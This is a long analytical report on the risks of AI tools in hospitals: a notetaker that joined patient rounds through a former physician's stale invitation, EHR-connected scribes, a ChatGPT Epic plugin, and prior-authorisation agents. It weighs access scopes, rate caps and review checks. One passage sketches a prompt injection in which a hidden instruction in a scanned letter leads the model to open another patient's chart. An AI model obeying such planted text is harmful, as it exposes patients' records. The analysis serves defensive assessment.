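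The hospital was responsible for the out-of-date invitation, the link that still worked and the lack of an effective check on who joined. As far as the letter shows, nobody attacked the hospital and no control failed. In the notation of the previous section, the rounds were part of R(∅), what the tool could reach while every existing boundary held. The deactivated email account was a working boundary, but the tool could reach the rounds without that account.

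Each step depended on the one before it, so blocking any step before the recording started would have prevented the recording. Turning off the automatic email would have kept the transcript out of 65 inboxes, but Otter.ai would still have held the recording, and the hospital might not have found out for a long time. If the rounds were weekly and covered seven patients each time, a tool that went unnoticed for a year would have recorded 364 patient discussions.

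### Testing the remedies against the route

After the breach, the hospital set its firewall to block Otter.ai and similar tools on site. This would not have prevented the recording, because a firewall can stop only traffic that crosses the hospital's own network, and the tool connected from outside to the company that hosted the meeting. Physicians on site connected to the same company through the firewall, but their connections carried only ordinary meeting traffic, which the firewall had to allow.

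The block would still have stopped anyone on the hospital's network from opening the transcript link, and it keeps people on site from recording through Otter's website.

Removing the physician from the invitation would have kept the tool out of the meeting, because it found the meeting through his calendar. The commissioner's office recommended that the hospital audit how it handles departures and make sure people who leave lose access to calendar invitations immediately. The organiser should also replace the meeting link, since a former colleague may have saved the old one.

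The office also recommended a compulsory lobby for every online meeting where staff discuss patients' health information, with the host approving each participant by hand. This would also have stopped the tool, provided the host recognised it and refused to admit it. A host could miss it among up to 65 people joining the same meeting, and Microsoft Teams has a button that lets the host admit everyone in the lobby at once.

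The lobby also needs the right setting. Teams has six options for who may skip it. By default, colleagues and registered guests skip it, while anonymous participants wait. For sensitive meetings in general, Microsoft suggests letting "People who were invited" skip the lobby, but that option relies on the invitation list, which was wrong in Ontario. A notetaker without a Teams account would still have had to wait, but the former physician could have joined directly if he had his own account. Only the strictest option, which makes everyone except the organisers wait, matches what the commissioner's office asked for.

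Meeting platforms have since added controls for these tools. Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization* describes a feature that tries to recognise outside bots and holds them in the lobby whatever the meeting's other settings. It is on by default, and Microsoft's *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) says its release was due to finish at the end of October 2026. Administrators can also have recognised bots refused automatically. That setting is off by default, and its release was due to finish in November, according to Microsoft's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026). Microsoft warns that some bots will escape detection. Zoom lets hosts block particular domains, a method that Stony Brook University's *Preventing 3rd Party AI Tools From Accessing Your Meetings*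 calls "not 100% effective".

A meeting lobby can't stop a legitimate participant from recording. Vosburg recorded a Google Meet session with Otter's browser extension, and the other participants received no notice. The hospital's firewall block might help if the person recording is on site, but the hospital has to rely on its rules if that person is at home.

The physician had completed privacy training in 2021 and 2022, but it did not cover AI tools. The hospital has since rewritten its training and its technology-use policy. Staff must now check the participant list and remove any unapproved AI tool before they discuss patients, which could have stopped the recording if someone had spotted the extra name. The commissioner's office also wanted the policy to be clearer that staff may use only hospital-approved devices for work. That rule might have kept the physician's personal address off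 the invitation, but it could not govern what he installed on his own device a year after he left.

### What departing staff leave behind

Hospitals had trouble with leftover access long before AI notetakers existed. *Colorado hospital failed to terminate former employee's access*, a notice from the US health department (HHS), describes how a former employee of Pagosa Springs Medical Center could still open a web-based scheduling calendar containing patients' information. The hospital agreed to a $111,400 settlement, which the American Hospital Association (2018) reported that December. The legal news site JD Supra adds that the access lasted two months and exposed the data of 557 people. The Ontario invitation stayed open more than seven times as long but exposed the data of seven. The damage therefore depends much less on how long access remains open than on what it opens and whether anyone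 uses it.

Audits suggest that such lapses are common, although none gives a rate for hospitals. CTV News' *3 provincial departments at risk for unauthorized access to personal information* reports that Alberta's auditor general tested 25 accounts in one part of the provincial government and found 13 that should have been removed from the network but were still there. Five of the 13 were used after the holder's employment ended, mainly to view the holder's own employment records. In Australia, the Queensland Audit Office's *Health 2025* (2026) found that the state's 16 hospital and health services had not finished acting on a 2022 recommendation to review their active users regularly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG) criticised the oversight of account removal in a system used by patient advocates, and found that many users didn't know they could open medical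 records through it.

Better account reviews would have helped in Colorado, but probably not in Ontario. These reviews check the logins a hospital has issued, and the former physician no longer had one. His access came from an entry in a calendar that the hospital did not control. An offboarding checklist that covers only accounts will miss this, as well as other access that staff take with them, such as links to shared documents or a place on a mailing list.

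### Why the hospital could not undo the disclosure

The hospital cancelled the invitation, which stopped the tool from joining later rounds. The copies already sent were much harder to deal with. The hospital told all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email, and 53 replied that they had deleted it or had never received it. The other 12, who appeared to have left the hospital, did not confirm. The commissioner's office told the hospital to delete the message from their old work mailboxes itself and to contact any who had received it at an outside address.

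Even the 53 replies are only assurances, because the hospital can't check whether anyone forwarded the summary or saved the transcript before replying. People who read a diagnosis may also remember it.

Otter.ai also held a copy of the recording. The hospital told the former physician to ask the company to delete it, presumably because the account was his. He confirmed removing hospital material from his own accounts and devices but did not respond about Otter.ai. The commissioner's office said that the hospital, as the organisation responsible for the information, should have approached the company itself. When the office wrote, 13 months after the meeting, nobody had confirmed that Otter.ai had deleted the recording.

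Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a lawsuit against Otter.ai but allowed claims of interception and eavesdropping to proceed. The law firm Baird Holm explains that the court found it plausible that Otter had kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing machine-learning models. The court was deciding whether the case could continue, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove any of this. Scassa notes that an Ontario hospital may not share patients' information for such training without their express consent, and that removing names is not enough to make a recording anonymous under the province's law. If a company had already trained a model on a recording, deleting the file would not reverse the training.

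The hospital notified the patients on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting. Five received letters. Two had died, and the hospital sent one notice to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's record because it knew of no trustee.

Stopping an agent sooner only limits how much more it can disclose. In this case, a boundary had to block the tool before the recording began, because the supplier already had the conversation by the time the tool sent the email.

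### What a list of approved agents would have missed

The hospital already had an AI governance committee, which included its privacy office and oversaw how the hospital bought and used AI tools. An inventory based on the committee's approvals might have included a scribe connected to the patient record, with a contract and a service account. It would not have included Otter.ai, because the hospital had not bought the tool or issued it any credentials, and the physician using it no longer worked there. Searching the hospital's computers for unapproved software would also have missed it, because he had installed it on his own device.

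An assessor who had never heard of Otter.ai could still have found the invitation by working backwards from the information, listing the regular meetings in which staff discuss patients and then everyone who could join them. In August 2024, before the physician installed the tool, that list would have shown a personal email address belonging to someone who had left the year before.

A health-data company can run the same check on its own calendar. Its support and project calls with hospitals may show a patient's chart on a shared screen, and the people invited may work for several organisations. The company can search its recurring invitations for addresses outside its own domain and ask the organisers to account for each one. For invitations that a hospital sent, the company has to ask the hospital to run the check, and it has to tell the hospital promptly when one of its own employees leaves.

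## An ambient scribe connected to the patient record

Otter.ai recorded the Ontario meeting without access to anyone's chart. A scribe that a hospital buys often has that access, because the patient's history improves the draft and the finished note has to go into the record. Corti's *Ambient scribe*, a guide from a supplier of speech software for healthcare, mentions three setups: the scribe runs inside the EHR, it sends notes to the EHR in the background, or the clinician copies and pastes them. The first two give the scribe some access to the record. A copy-and-paste scribe needs no EHR credential, so a fault in it could expose recordings and drafts but not charts.

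### From the conversation to the chart

*SMART FHIR app launch* describes how Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, can start from within the EHR. The EHR opens a web address with a code for that launch. Dragon Copilot then obtains an authorisation code and exchanges it for an access token. The EHR also supplies the clinician's user ID and an identifier that links each recording to the visit. Microsoft's list of what the EHR must supply doesn't include a patient identifier, and Microsoft names no scopes for clinical data, so a hospital can't tell from this description whether the token gives access to one patient's chart, many or none.

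The clinician then records the visit, often on a phone. If the hospital uses Epic, a widely used American EHR, the recorder can run inside Epic's mobile apps. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot for Epic Support Guide* (2024), which uses an earlier name for the product, does not identify the credential the recorder uses, though the physician has presumably logged in to the app. In the version for nurses, recording may start automatically if the hospital has chosen that setting, according to Microsoft's *Get oriented with the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses*.

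The audio goes to the supplier for transcription. When another company's software connects to Dragon Copilot, it presents a token from Entra, Microsoft's login service. Microsoft requires the token to identify that company, but identifying the hospital is optional.

The scribe may also read the chart to draft a useful note. When a clinician launches an app from an open chart, Epic returns the access token with identifiers for that patient and visit. The app sends the token with each request for diagnoses, medications or test results. Corti also suggests taking the reason for the appointment from the scheduling system, which may require a separate credential.

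A language model on the supplier's servers turns the transcript and the chart extracts into a draft. The model needs no EHR credential if another component has already fetched the extracts. Microsoft's launch, set-up and support pages do not name the credentials that Dragon Copilot's components use to authenticate to one another.

The clinician reviews and edits the draft under their own login. *AI Scribe Integration Failure Modes Across OpenEMR, Epic, and Oracle Health*, a guide from the healthcare software company CapMinds, notes that the US Medicare agency expects the treating clinician to sign AI-drafted notes.

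Finally, the scribe files the note in the chart. Commure's *Appointment based integration* describes a scribe that finds the chart through the appointment and does this without the clinician opening the EHR. In Microsoft's *Setup checklist embedded*, which covers Dragon Copilot in Epic, the hospital creates a user for backend services and gives its ID to Microsoft's engineer, who supplies a client ID and a secret. This user is a service account, and according to Epic's documentation, backend apps have system-level authorisation. The checklist does not explain which steps use this account or which charts it can open. This is the most important gap in the public documentation for a blast-radius assessment, but a hospital can fill it by checking the account's permissions in its own EHR.

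### What each boundary holds back

Suppose a hospital group with 1.2 million charts buys a scribe for its physicians. One physician, who sees 20 patients a day, launches the scribe from the EHR in the morning, before she opens any chart. Epic offers this kind of launch so that an app can move between patients without restarting. The scribe receives a token with the scopes `user/*.rs` and `user/DocumentReference.c`, so it can read whatever she can read and add documents wherever she can add them.

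The scribe's software attaches the current patient's identifier to every query and holds each note until the physician signs it. The supplier hosts the drafting service behind a firewall that allows connections only to the EHR and the transcription company.

| Boundary that fails | Enforced by | What the scribe can read | What it can write or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | The current patient's chart | Signed notes in that chart |
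| Patient filter | Scribe's software | Any chart the physician can open | Signed notes in any of those charts |
| Token's scopes | EHR | The current patient's chart | Also orders and anything else the physician may enter in that chart |
| Physician's permissions | EHR | Also restricted entries in the current patient's chart | Signed notes in that chart |
| Refresh token's expiry | EHR | The same chart, for longer | The same notes, for longer |
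| Network restriction | Supplier's firewall | The current patient's chart | Also the patient's recording and chart, to any internet address |
| Signature check | Scribe's software | The current patient's chart | Unsigned notes in that chart |
| Patient filter and signature check | Scribe's software | Any chart the physician can open | Unsigned notes in any of those charts |

The hospital could move the patient filter into the EHR by issuing a `patient/` token for each visit, although the physician would have to launch the scribe 20 times a day. A smaller failure is possible with either design. CapMinds warns that a clinician may switch to the next patient while the scribe still holds the previous one. The filter then limits the scribe to the wrong patient, and the note goes into that patient's chart. CapMinds recommends checking the patient, visit and clinician again immediately before filing.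 This check matters more for a scribe like Commure's, because the clinician may not have the chart on screen when the note is filed.

If the scopes fail, the scribe can't read anything more than it already could, because `user/*.rs` covers every type of entry. The hospital could use the scopes to restrict reading by listing only the types a note needs. The scopes matter much more for writing, since the physician's own rights include prescribing. Microsoft advertises that Dragon Copilot can capture more than 12 types of order from a conversation. If the supplier in the example added such a feature and the hospital widened the scopes to match, a failed signature check could let the scribe file an order that nobody had reviewed.

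The EHR checks each request against the physician's permissions because the token is hers. With a backend account, requests would identify only the scribe, and the supplier's software would have to determine what each physician may see. Epic warns developers who choose this approach that they are responsible for authenticating users and controlling their access, and that checks on a user's own computer are not secure because the user may be able to bypass them. With a backend account, one fault in the supplier's software could remove both the permission check and the patient filter.

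A refresh token can extend the scribe's access after its access token expires. Epic gives some launched apps an hour of access by default, and says that apps embedded in the EHR rarely need refresh tokens because the access token outlasts the task. If an app uses them, the hospital can set their duration during installation or let the app renew its access indefinitely. In the example, the refresh token lasts 12 hours. Without it, a fault that began as the physician went home could last an hour at most, but one that began at nine in the morning could last much longer because she would keep launching the scribe for new patients.

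If the network restriction fails, the scribe can't read any more data than before, but it can send the recordings and chart extracts of 20 patients a day to any address. One step for the hospital on Microsoft's checklist is to complete a network allow list. Like the Ontario hospital's firewall, this list controls only traffic on the hospital's own network, not connections from the supplier's servers. The hospital has to ask the supplier for evidence that it restricts those connections. The supplier's restriction may also protect recordings from many other hospitals.

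The best place for the signature check depends on the EHR. According to CapMinds, Oracle Health's interface accepts a note from an app that uses a clinician's access only if the app marks the note as final. The clinician must then normally review the note before it leaves the scribe, so the signature check is in the same software as the patient filter. If an EHR accepts drafts, it can hold the note until the physician signs, and a faulty scribe cannot sign for her.

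An unsigned note in the wrong chart can do harm before anyone finds it, for instance if another clinician relies on its false statement that the patient has no allergies. CapMinds adds that Epic's interface can file a note to a closed visit, which clinicians may have little reason to look at again.

### What a clinician's access includes

The physician in the example sees 20 patients a day, or one in every 60,000 people with a chart. She can open far more charts than that because the hospital can't predict whom she will treat. A patient may arrive by ambulance, or a colleague may ask for a second opinion, and refusing her the chart could delay care. A scribe that uses her access can open all the same charts, although it only needs the chart of the patient in the room.

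*PHIPA Decision 298* (2025), issued by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario under the province's health-privacy law, shows how far one physician's access can extend. Three hospitals in and around Windsor shared an EHR. A physician with privileges at one of them searched it for newborn boys, then contacted parents to offer circumcisions at a private clinic he partly owned. Between 20 April and 7 May 2024 he ran 146 searches by sex and date of birth, which could have shown him details of 831 patients. He texted 17 parents and made 74 calls, some of them to his own patients.

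He did all this without opening a chart, so an alert that counted opened charts would not have detected it. The search results alone included names, dates of birth, phone numbers, health card numbers and information about hospital visits.

The physician's hospital assigned access by role, trained its staff, displayed a privacy warning at login and audited access at random. The commissioner found these measures reasonable, but the hospitals still learned of the searches from patients. One mother got a call in hospital the day after giving birth and complained on 26 April. A second complained on 6 May. The physician's hospital heard the next day and told him to stop, which he did. The commissioner later fined him C$5,000 and the clinic C$7,500.

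This case shows that role-based access may put no limit on which patients a physician can look up, even at hospitals where he does not work, though a single case can't show how many charts clinicians can usually open. A scribe with the physician's token could have run the same 146 searches in 15 seconds at ten a second. The hospitals have since considered blocking broad searches by sex and date of birth and removing names, phone numbers and addresses from the first page of results. Both changes would also reduce what software could collect with a clinician's token.

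### Charts that need an emergency override

Some charts, such as those of hospital employees, public figures or psychiatric patients, have an extra lock. A clinician who urgently needs such a chart can override the lock by giving a reason, and the EHR logs the override so that someone can review it later. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm.

The lock deters misuse because a person has to stop, give a reason and perhaps defend it afterwards. These steps wouldn't slow down a program, which could enter the same plausible reason thousands of times. Veradigm, another EHR supplier, therefore gives apps access to the same patients' records as the clinician using them, but not the ability to override the lock, according to its *Authorization flow*. CapMinds reports that Epic has specific error messages for charts behind such a lock.

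A supplier could undo this protection by accident. Suppose a scribe holds both the physician's token and a backend account, and its software retries any refused request with the other credential. If the hospital never applied the lock to the backend account, the retry succeeds without anyone giving a reason. CapMinds advises suppliers not to let a refusal lead to uncontrolled retries or to another route into the chart.

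Hospitals should also test what happens after a physician manually overrides the lock on a patient's record. The scribe may need the chart during the visit, because the physician will want a note for that patient too. The scribe's access should end with the visit, even if the physician's continues.

### A clinician's access, lent to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read patient records entirely through each clinician's own Epic account. Once a hospital has set up the plugin and a clinician has signed in, the plugin can retrieve notes, medications, diagnoses, visits and laboratory results for patients whose charts that clinician may open. It cannot change the record, place orders, message patients or override a chart's restrictions.

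The clinician chooses a patient by typing a name or record number into the conversation. OpenAI describes no filter that limits the plugin to the chart on the clinician's screen. The plugin can therefore reach every chart the clinician is allowed to open, even when every boundary works. The scribe in the example can reach all of those charts only if its patient filter fails. Unlike the plugin, however, the scribe can write to the record.

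Suppose a scanned letter in one patient's chart contains a hidden instruction for the model to look up a second patient. If the model followed it, Epic would return the second chart, because the clinician has the right to see both. The second patient's details would appear in the clinician's own conversation. They would stay there unless the clinician had also connected a tool that sends data elsewhere. Read-only access to Epic would not stop that tool from sending them out.

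Individual sign-in still has advantages over a shared backend account. Epic applies each clinician's restrictions, and if someone takes over one clinician's connection, the hospital can cut off that login without interrupting the others. The hospital's Epic administrators can also limit the types of data the plugin may retrieve without changing what the clinician can see. OpenAI doesn't state how long a connection lasts and only tells users to reconnect if their sign-in expires.

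### Six hours without a patient filter

Suppose a physician has 20 patients one day, and a faulty update removes the patient filter from her scribe at 9 a.m. The scribe starts reading the charts she can open, which the EHR supplies at ten a second, until the hospital cuts off access at 3 p.m. In those six hours, the scribe can read 216,000 charts, or 18 percent of the total.

Tighter permissions for the physician would have to be drastic to change this result. If the hospital closed half of all charts to her, she could still open 600,000, and the scribe would still get through 216,000 of them. A limit on speed works much better:

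| Limit on the scribe | Most charts read in six hours |
|---|---|
| None | 216,000 |
| Access ends after one hour, with no renewal or new launch | 36,000 |
| 60 charts an hour | 360 |
| Only the patients on the physician's schedule that day | 20 |

Epic advises developers to build in a limit on how many requests their apps send, mainly to protect hospitals' systems from overload. A faulty update that removes the filter could also remove this limit, so the figure of 360 holds only if the EHR or a gateway run by the hospital enforces the limit.

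The cap also has to count patients who appear in search results. The Windsor physician's searches returned an average of just under six patients each. A scribe running ten searches a second could list all 1.2 million people in about six hours without opening a chart, if no two searches returned the same patient.

A faulty update would probably reach every physician's scribe at once. If 500 physicians use the scribe, each with a separate cap, the scribes can together read 180,000 charts in six hours, nearly as many as one scribe without a cap. The hospital therefore needs a second cap for the product as a whole. If each physician has 20 visits in an eight-hour day, all 500 see a total of 1,250 patients an hour. A combined limit of 1,500 charts an hour would leave some room for busy periods and hold the six-hour total to 9,000.

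Six hours may also be too short an estimate. Epic warns that a developer's changes to an app's registration, including the types of data it may request, can take up to 12 hours to reach a hospital. Without a cap, the scribe could read 432,000 charts in that time.

Stopping someone with a stolen key could take even longer. Some apps prove their identity with a private key, and Epic can keep a copy of the matching public key for up to 29 hours unless the developer has set a shorter period. During that time, the thief could keep obtaining tokens even if the developer had withdrawn the key. Over 29 hours, they could read 1,044,000 charts at ten a second, or 1,740 with a cap of 60 an hour. The hospital can deactivate the app in its own EHR without waiting for the developer, and its staff should practise doing so.

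### What a cap costs the clinician and the note

With 20 visits in eight hours, the physician's scribe needs to open an average of 2.5 charts an hour. A cap of 60 charts an hour is 24 times that, so she would never notice it on an ordinary day.

She would notice if the cap counted requests instead of charts. One chart can take many requests, because medications, diagnoses, results and earlier notes may each need a separate one. Epic gives the example of an app that makes 100 requests per patient per day. At that rate the scribe would make 250 an hour, and a cap of 60 requests would cut it off during the first visit. Patients with long histories would probably be affected most, since their charts take the most requests and their new notes depend most on what is in those charts. If the system can only count requests, the hospital should measure normal use first and set the cap well above it.

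The scribe's behavior when it reaches the cap affects the patient's safety. HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* warns that a server may report a successful search while leaving out results that the user's permissions do not cover. If a cap worked the same way, the scribe could receive an empty allergy list and write that the patient has no known allergies. A clear refusal is safer. CapMinds notes that Oracle Health returns an error for too many requests and recommends trying again at increasing intervals, so the draft would arrive late but complete. If the scribe can't wait, the draft should state which parts of the chart are missing, and the physician will have to look them up and add them.

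Some work needs many charts at once. A physician taking over 80 inpatients at the start of a shift might want a summary of each, and an hourly cap of 60 would leave 20 for the second hour. The hospital could raise the limit for that role to 120, which would double the six-hour total to 720 charts.

The limit to scheduled patients is much tighter but interrupts work more often. A walk-in or emergency patient would not be on the list, so the physician would have to add the patient first or write the note by hand. This limit would probably suit an outpatient clinic better than an emergency department.

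None of these limits has to apply to the physician. If the scribe reaches its cap, she can still open any chart through her own login, so the patient's treatment does not have to wait for the note.

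## A prior-authorisation agent working between hospital and insurer

A prior-authorisation agent sends parts of the chart to the insurer and can look up information the insurer holds, whereas a scribe's notes stay in the hospital's own record.

US insurers often require prior authorisation, their agreement to pay, before expensive scans, operations and drugs. A hospital that goes ahead without it may not get paid, so staff usually wait for the answer before booking the patient.

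Suppose a hospital with 300,000 charts runs an agent that requests approval for scans. On a normal day its clinicians order 60 scans that need approval from one insurer, which has two million members. The agent handles each order in six steps:

1. It checks the patient's coverage and whether the scan needs approval.
2. It searches the chart for evidence, such as earlier scans and treatments that failed.
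3. It fills in the insurer's form.
4. It submits the form with supporting documents, once a nurse has approved them.
5. It checks for a decision and answers requests for more information.
6. If the insurer refuses, it drafts an appeal.

The agent can deal with the insurer through standard interfaces between the two organisations' computers, or log in to the insurer's website as a member of staff would.

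### When insurers must offer the interfaces

The US rule behind the interfaces is CMS-0057-F, issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programmes. It applies to insurers in government-regulated programmes, such as Medicaid managed care. According to CMS (2024), their operational duties generally began on 1 January 2026. Their duty to offer the interfaces generally begins on 1 January 2027, though exact dates vary by type of insurer. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights Challenges of Interoperability and Prior Authorization Rule* reports that the operational duties include deciding standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Insurers must also give a specific reason for a refusal, which helps anyone drafting an appeal.

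The technical details come from Da Vinci, an HL7 project in which insurers, hospitals and software companies write guides to using FHIR. One guide (version 2.2.1) covers finding out whether an order needs approval, a second (version 2.2.0) covers the form, and a third (version 2.2.1) covers the request itself. The US government's health-technology office adopted these versions, effective 1 October 2026 (ONC, 2026).

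Many insurers will miss the January deadline or only just meet it. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) describes an industry survey in which one insurer in ten was completely ready and 17 percent had not started. The rule does not require hospitals to use the interfaces, but they have a growing reason to. According to WEDI, the industry group that ran the survey, a Medicare reporting measure on electronic prior authorisation is an optional bonus in 2027 and becomes mandatory in 2028. CMS has also proposed extending the interfaces to drugs, with a suggested date of 1 October 2027, but has not finalised this. A hospital's agent will therefore probably need both the interfaces and the website logins for some years.

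### A request through the interfaces

When a clinician enters an order, the hospital's EHR queries the insurer's server to find out whether the order needs approval. If it does, the insurer supplies a form with built-in queries that fill in some answers from the chart. The agent completes the rest and packages the form, the order and the supporting documents together. HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG*, which covers the request itself, sets a target of 15 seconds from submission to reply. An insurer that needs longer marks the request as pending and sends a notice when something changes.

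In the example, the agent uses a service account whose token gives access to test results, diagnoses and documents. A program called the order queue gives the agent one order at a time and attaches that patient's identifier to every query. A second program, the submission service, removes documents the form does not require and holds each request for the nurse.

| Boundary that fails | Enforced by | What opens |
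|---|---|---|
| None | | One patient's results, diagnoses and documents; requests the nurse has approved |
| Patient limit | Order queue | The same types of entry in 300,000 charts |
| Token's scopes | Hospital's EHR | The rest of the current patient's chart |
| Attachment check | Submission service | Anything the agent has read about the patient can go to the insurer, unless the nurse takes it out |
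| Insurer's matching of member and clinician | Insurer | Decisions about other hospitals' patients, if the agent has their member numbers |
| Approval before submission | Submission service | New, changed and cancelled requests go out unread |
| Patient limit and both checks on what goes out | Order queue and submission service | Entries from 300,000 charts can go to the insurer unread |

The insurer's form is another limit on what the program running it requests, but only if that program works correctly. The form's queries are supposed to fetch only what the decision requires. Version 2.1.0 of HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to the forms makes insurers responsible for writing them that way and bans hidden questions that draw on the chart. But a program that needs one test result may hold a token that covers every observation for that patient, so a faulty program could read more than the form requires.

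HL7 also tells hospitals to configure their EHRs to refuse any search without a patient identifier. That would have blocked the Windsor physician's searches for newborn boys, but it would not stop an agent that worked through a list of identifiers one at a time.

Attachments can grow unintentionally because the package must contain every record the request refers to, and every record those records refer to in turn. A scanned letter is included whole, even if one paragraph discusses the patient's depression. The nurse is the last person who could notice this, but the guide leaves that review to the hospital. HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG* requires software to let a provider review the data before it is sent, but prohibits software from making the review mandatory. A supplier can therefore comply with the guide and deliver an agent that submits everything without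 anyone reading it.

### How each organisation can expose the other's data

Under HL7's specification, the hospital's first query can include an access token that lets the insurer's server read the hospital's records. This is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. An attacker who broke into the insurer's server and copied the tokens could read hospital records until the tokens expired, while the hospital's own boundaries all appeared to be working.

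The scopes determine how much they could read. A hospital with several record systems may put an intermediary in front of them. Under HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to the first query, the token should then cover the relevant data in all of those systems. The EHR also sends this query before anyone knows whether the order needs approval, so the insurer's server may receive tokens for patients whose treatment never needed approval.

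The hospital has the final say over what data the insurer's server may access, according to HL7's *Da Vinci* page on the privacy of these queries. Insurers may keep the data only for audit or to help complete the form, and they should not pass tokens to outside organisations unless an agreement allows central auditing. The hospital can't enforce these rules on the insurer once it has sent the token, but it can issue tokens that cover one patient and expire within minutes.

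Insurers must also answer status queries from systems other than the one that made the authorisation request, because the patient or another clinic may need the decision. The query has to match the patient's member number and the national identification number of the clinician who ordered or will provide the treatment. The US government publishes clinicians' numbers, so the member number is the only part that isn't public. HL7 acknowledges that knowing the member number "may not be sufficient access-control" and has asked for suggestions.

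The hospital's agent is already logged in to the insurer as a hospital system, while a stranger with a list of member numbers would still have to get past that login. In the example, the insurer also checks that the clinician works at the hospital making the query. If that check failed, the agent could use its hospital's connection to learn from the insurer's records that a patient was waiting for cancer treatment at a hospital across town.

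The insurer can also attach an incoming request to the wrong member. The hospital's evidence then ends up in that member's file, where the member or their doctors may see it.

### Logging in to the insurer's website

Now suppose the insurer has no working interface. Six people on the hospital's authorisation team share one login to the insurer's website, and the agent uses it too. The website lets the hospital look up any member by name and date of birth, because staff have to check the coverage of new patients. The agent still reads the chart through the EHR, but its own software now checks the attachments and waits for the nurse.

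| Boundary that fails | Enforced by | What opens |
|---|---|---|
| None | | One patient's results, diagnoses and documents; coverage of any member whose name and birth date the agent has |
| Patient limit | Order queue | The same types of entry in 300,000 charts, and the coverage of any member it can identify from them |
| Token's scopes | Hospital's EHR | The rest of the current patient's chart |
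| Attachment check | Agent's software | Any file the agent can open can go to the insurer, unless the nurse takes it out |
| Insurer's matching of member and hospital | Insurer | Other hospitals' requests for the members it looks up |
| Limits on the shared login | Insurer | Administrators' pages, where the agent could create more logins |
| Approval before submission | Agent's software | Requests that the agent submits or withdraws under the team's name |

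The agent shares the hospital team's login to the insurer's site, which makes mistakes harder to trace. If a request is withdrawn, the insurer's log shows only the team's account, and the hospital has to work out whether the agent or one of six people did it. Sharing the login also makes the agent slower to stop, because disabling it would leave the whole team unable to work, so a manager may hesitate or try to fix the agent first. If the site sends a code to confirm each login, the agent also needs access to the mailbox or phone that receives the code, and the blast-radius assessment has to include that account too.

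A separate login for the agent solves most of this. The insurer would have to agree to issue one, preferably without the right to create users or withdraw requests.

The website has one advantage over the interfaces. The insurer's server never receives a token for the hospital's EHR, so a break-in at the insurer would expose only what the hospital had already sent.

Some hospitals may use two channels for a single request, because HL7's *Da Vinci Clinical Data Exchange (CDex)* lets a hospital that made its request by website, fax or phone send the attachments through a standard interface. An assessor then has to follow the request through both channels, since a check on the interface would not catch a file that the agent uploaded to the website.

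### False answers, cancelled requests and lost time

An insurer may ask on its form whether the patient has completed six weeks of physiotherapy. The agent finds a referral to a physiotherapist and answers yes, although the patient never went. The hospital has then made a false statement to the insurer. If this happens repeatedly, the insurer may demand its money back or allege fraud.

Faster decisions leave less time to catch this. The insurers' trade association has pledged that at least 80 percent of approvals will come within seconds when the request is electronic and complete, according to AJMC (2026). That is good for patients, but it also means the insurer may approve the scan without anyone there reading the physiotherapy answer, so the nurse's check matters more.

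The agent can also cancel the hospital's authorisation requests. The Da Vinci guide uses the same operation to submit, change and cancel requests. To cancel a whole request, the sender refers to the original and adds a cancellation code, without listing the treatments. Permission to use the operation therefore covers all three actions, so a hospital that wants its agent to submit requests but never cancel them needs a program that inspects each message.

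Duplicates usually start with a lost reply. If the connection times out, the agent can't tell whether the insurer received the request. If it assumes the request failed, it may submit the same scan twice, and the insurer may query what looks like duplicate treatment. The agent should look for an existing request before it resends. HL7 distinguishes temporary errors, which resending may fix, from errors that resending won't fix. An agent that treats every error as temporary will keep sending a request that the insurer has already refused to process. The insurer also won't accept changes to a denied request, so each attempt to "correct" one creates another new request.

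The patient mostly experiences these errors as delay. Suppose the agent cancels a request by mistake, staff notice three days later, and the insurer takes the full seven days to decide on the replacement. The patient has then waited ten days for a decision that might have been hours away. An assessment that covered only privacy would miss this harm, because no data leaked.

### One request every ten seconds, all night

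Suppose a faulty update makes the agent treat old scan orders as new ones and removes the nurse's approval step. The fault begins at 5 p.m., when the authorisation team goes home, and nobody checks on the agent until 7 a.m. The agent submits one request every ten seconds. Over the 14 hours it submits 5,040, as many as the hospital normally sends in 84 working days.

If each request concerns a different patient, the insurer receives evidence from 5,040 charts that it had no reason to see. Cancelling the requests would stop the reviews, but the insurer would still have the evidence. For requests that the insurer first marked as pending, HL7 requires the record to stay available for queries until at least six months after the treatment was due to finish. Staff would need 420 hours to check all 5,040 at five minutes each.

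A cap of 150 requests a day would leave plenty of room for the usual 60. Its effect depends on how the hospital defines a day:

| Control | Requests sent overnight |
|---|---|
| None | 5,040 |
| 150 per calendar day | 240 |
| 150 in any 24 hours | 90 |
| A person checks the first 20 before any go out | 0 |

By 5 p.m. the agent has sent that day's 60 genuine requests, which leaves 90 under the cap. It sends all 90 in 15 minutes. If the cap applies per calendar day, the count resets at midnight and the agent sends another 150. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this, but it would also delay the next morning's genuine requests until someone raised the cap.

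Under the independent check, the submission service holds the first 20 requests after any update until a person has compared them with the charts. No reviewer works at night, so nothing goes out, and in the morning the reviewer finds 20 requests for scans that patients had months ago. The reviewer should read the chart itself, because a summary from the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

This check is much weaker against a fault that affects only some requests. If errors are spread evenly and one request in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance falls to 18 percent. The reviewer would then probably release the batch, and about 50 of the 5,040 requests would contain an error. With the 24-hour cap as well, about one of the night's 90 requests would contain an error.

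The main drawback of both controls is that they delay urgent requests. A patient who needs a scan tonight can't wait for a reviewer who arrives at 7 a.m., so on-call staff need a way to submit a request themselves.

Like the scribe's cap, both controls have to run outside the software that the update changed. The agent's cap should also cover status queries. HL7 asks hospitals to avoid repetitive queries but sets no retry limit on queries that a user starts. An agent making one status query every ten seconds could look up 5,040 members in the same night without submitting anything.

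### What the TriZetto breach exposed

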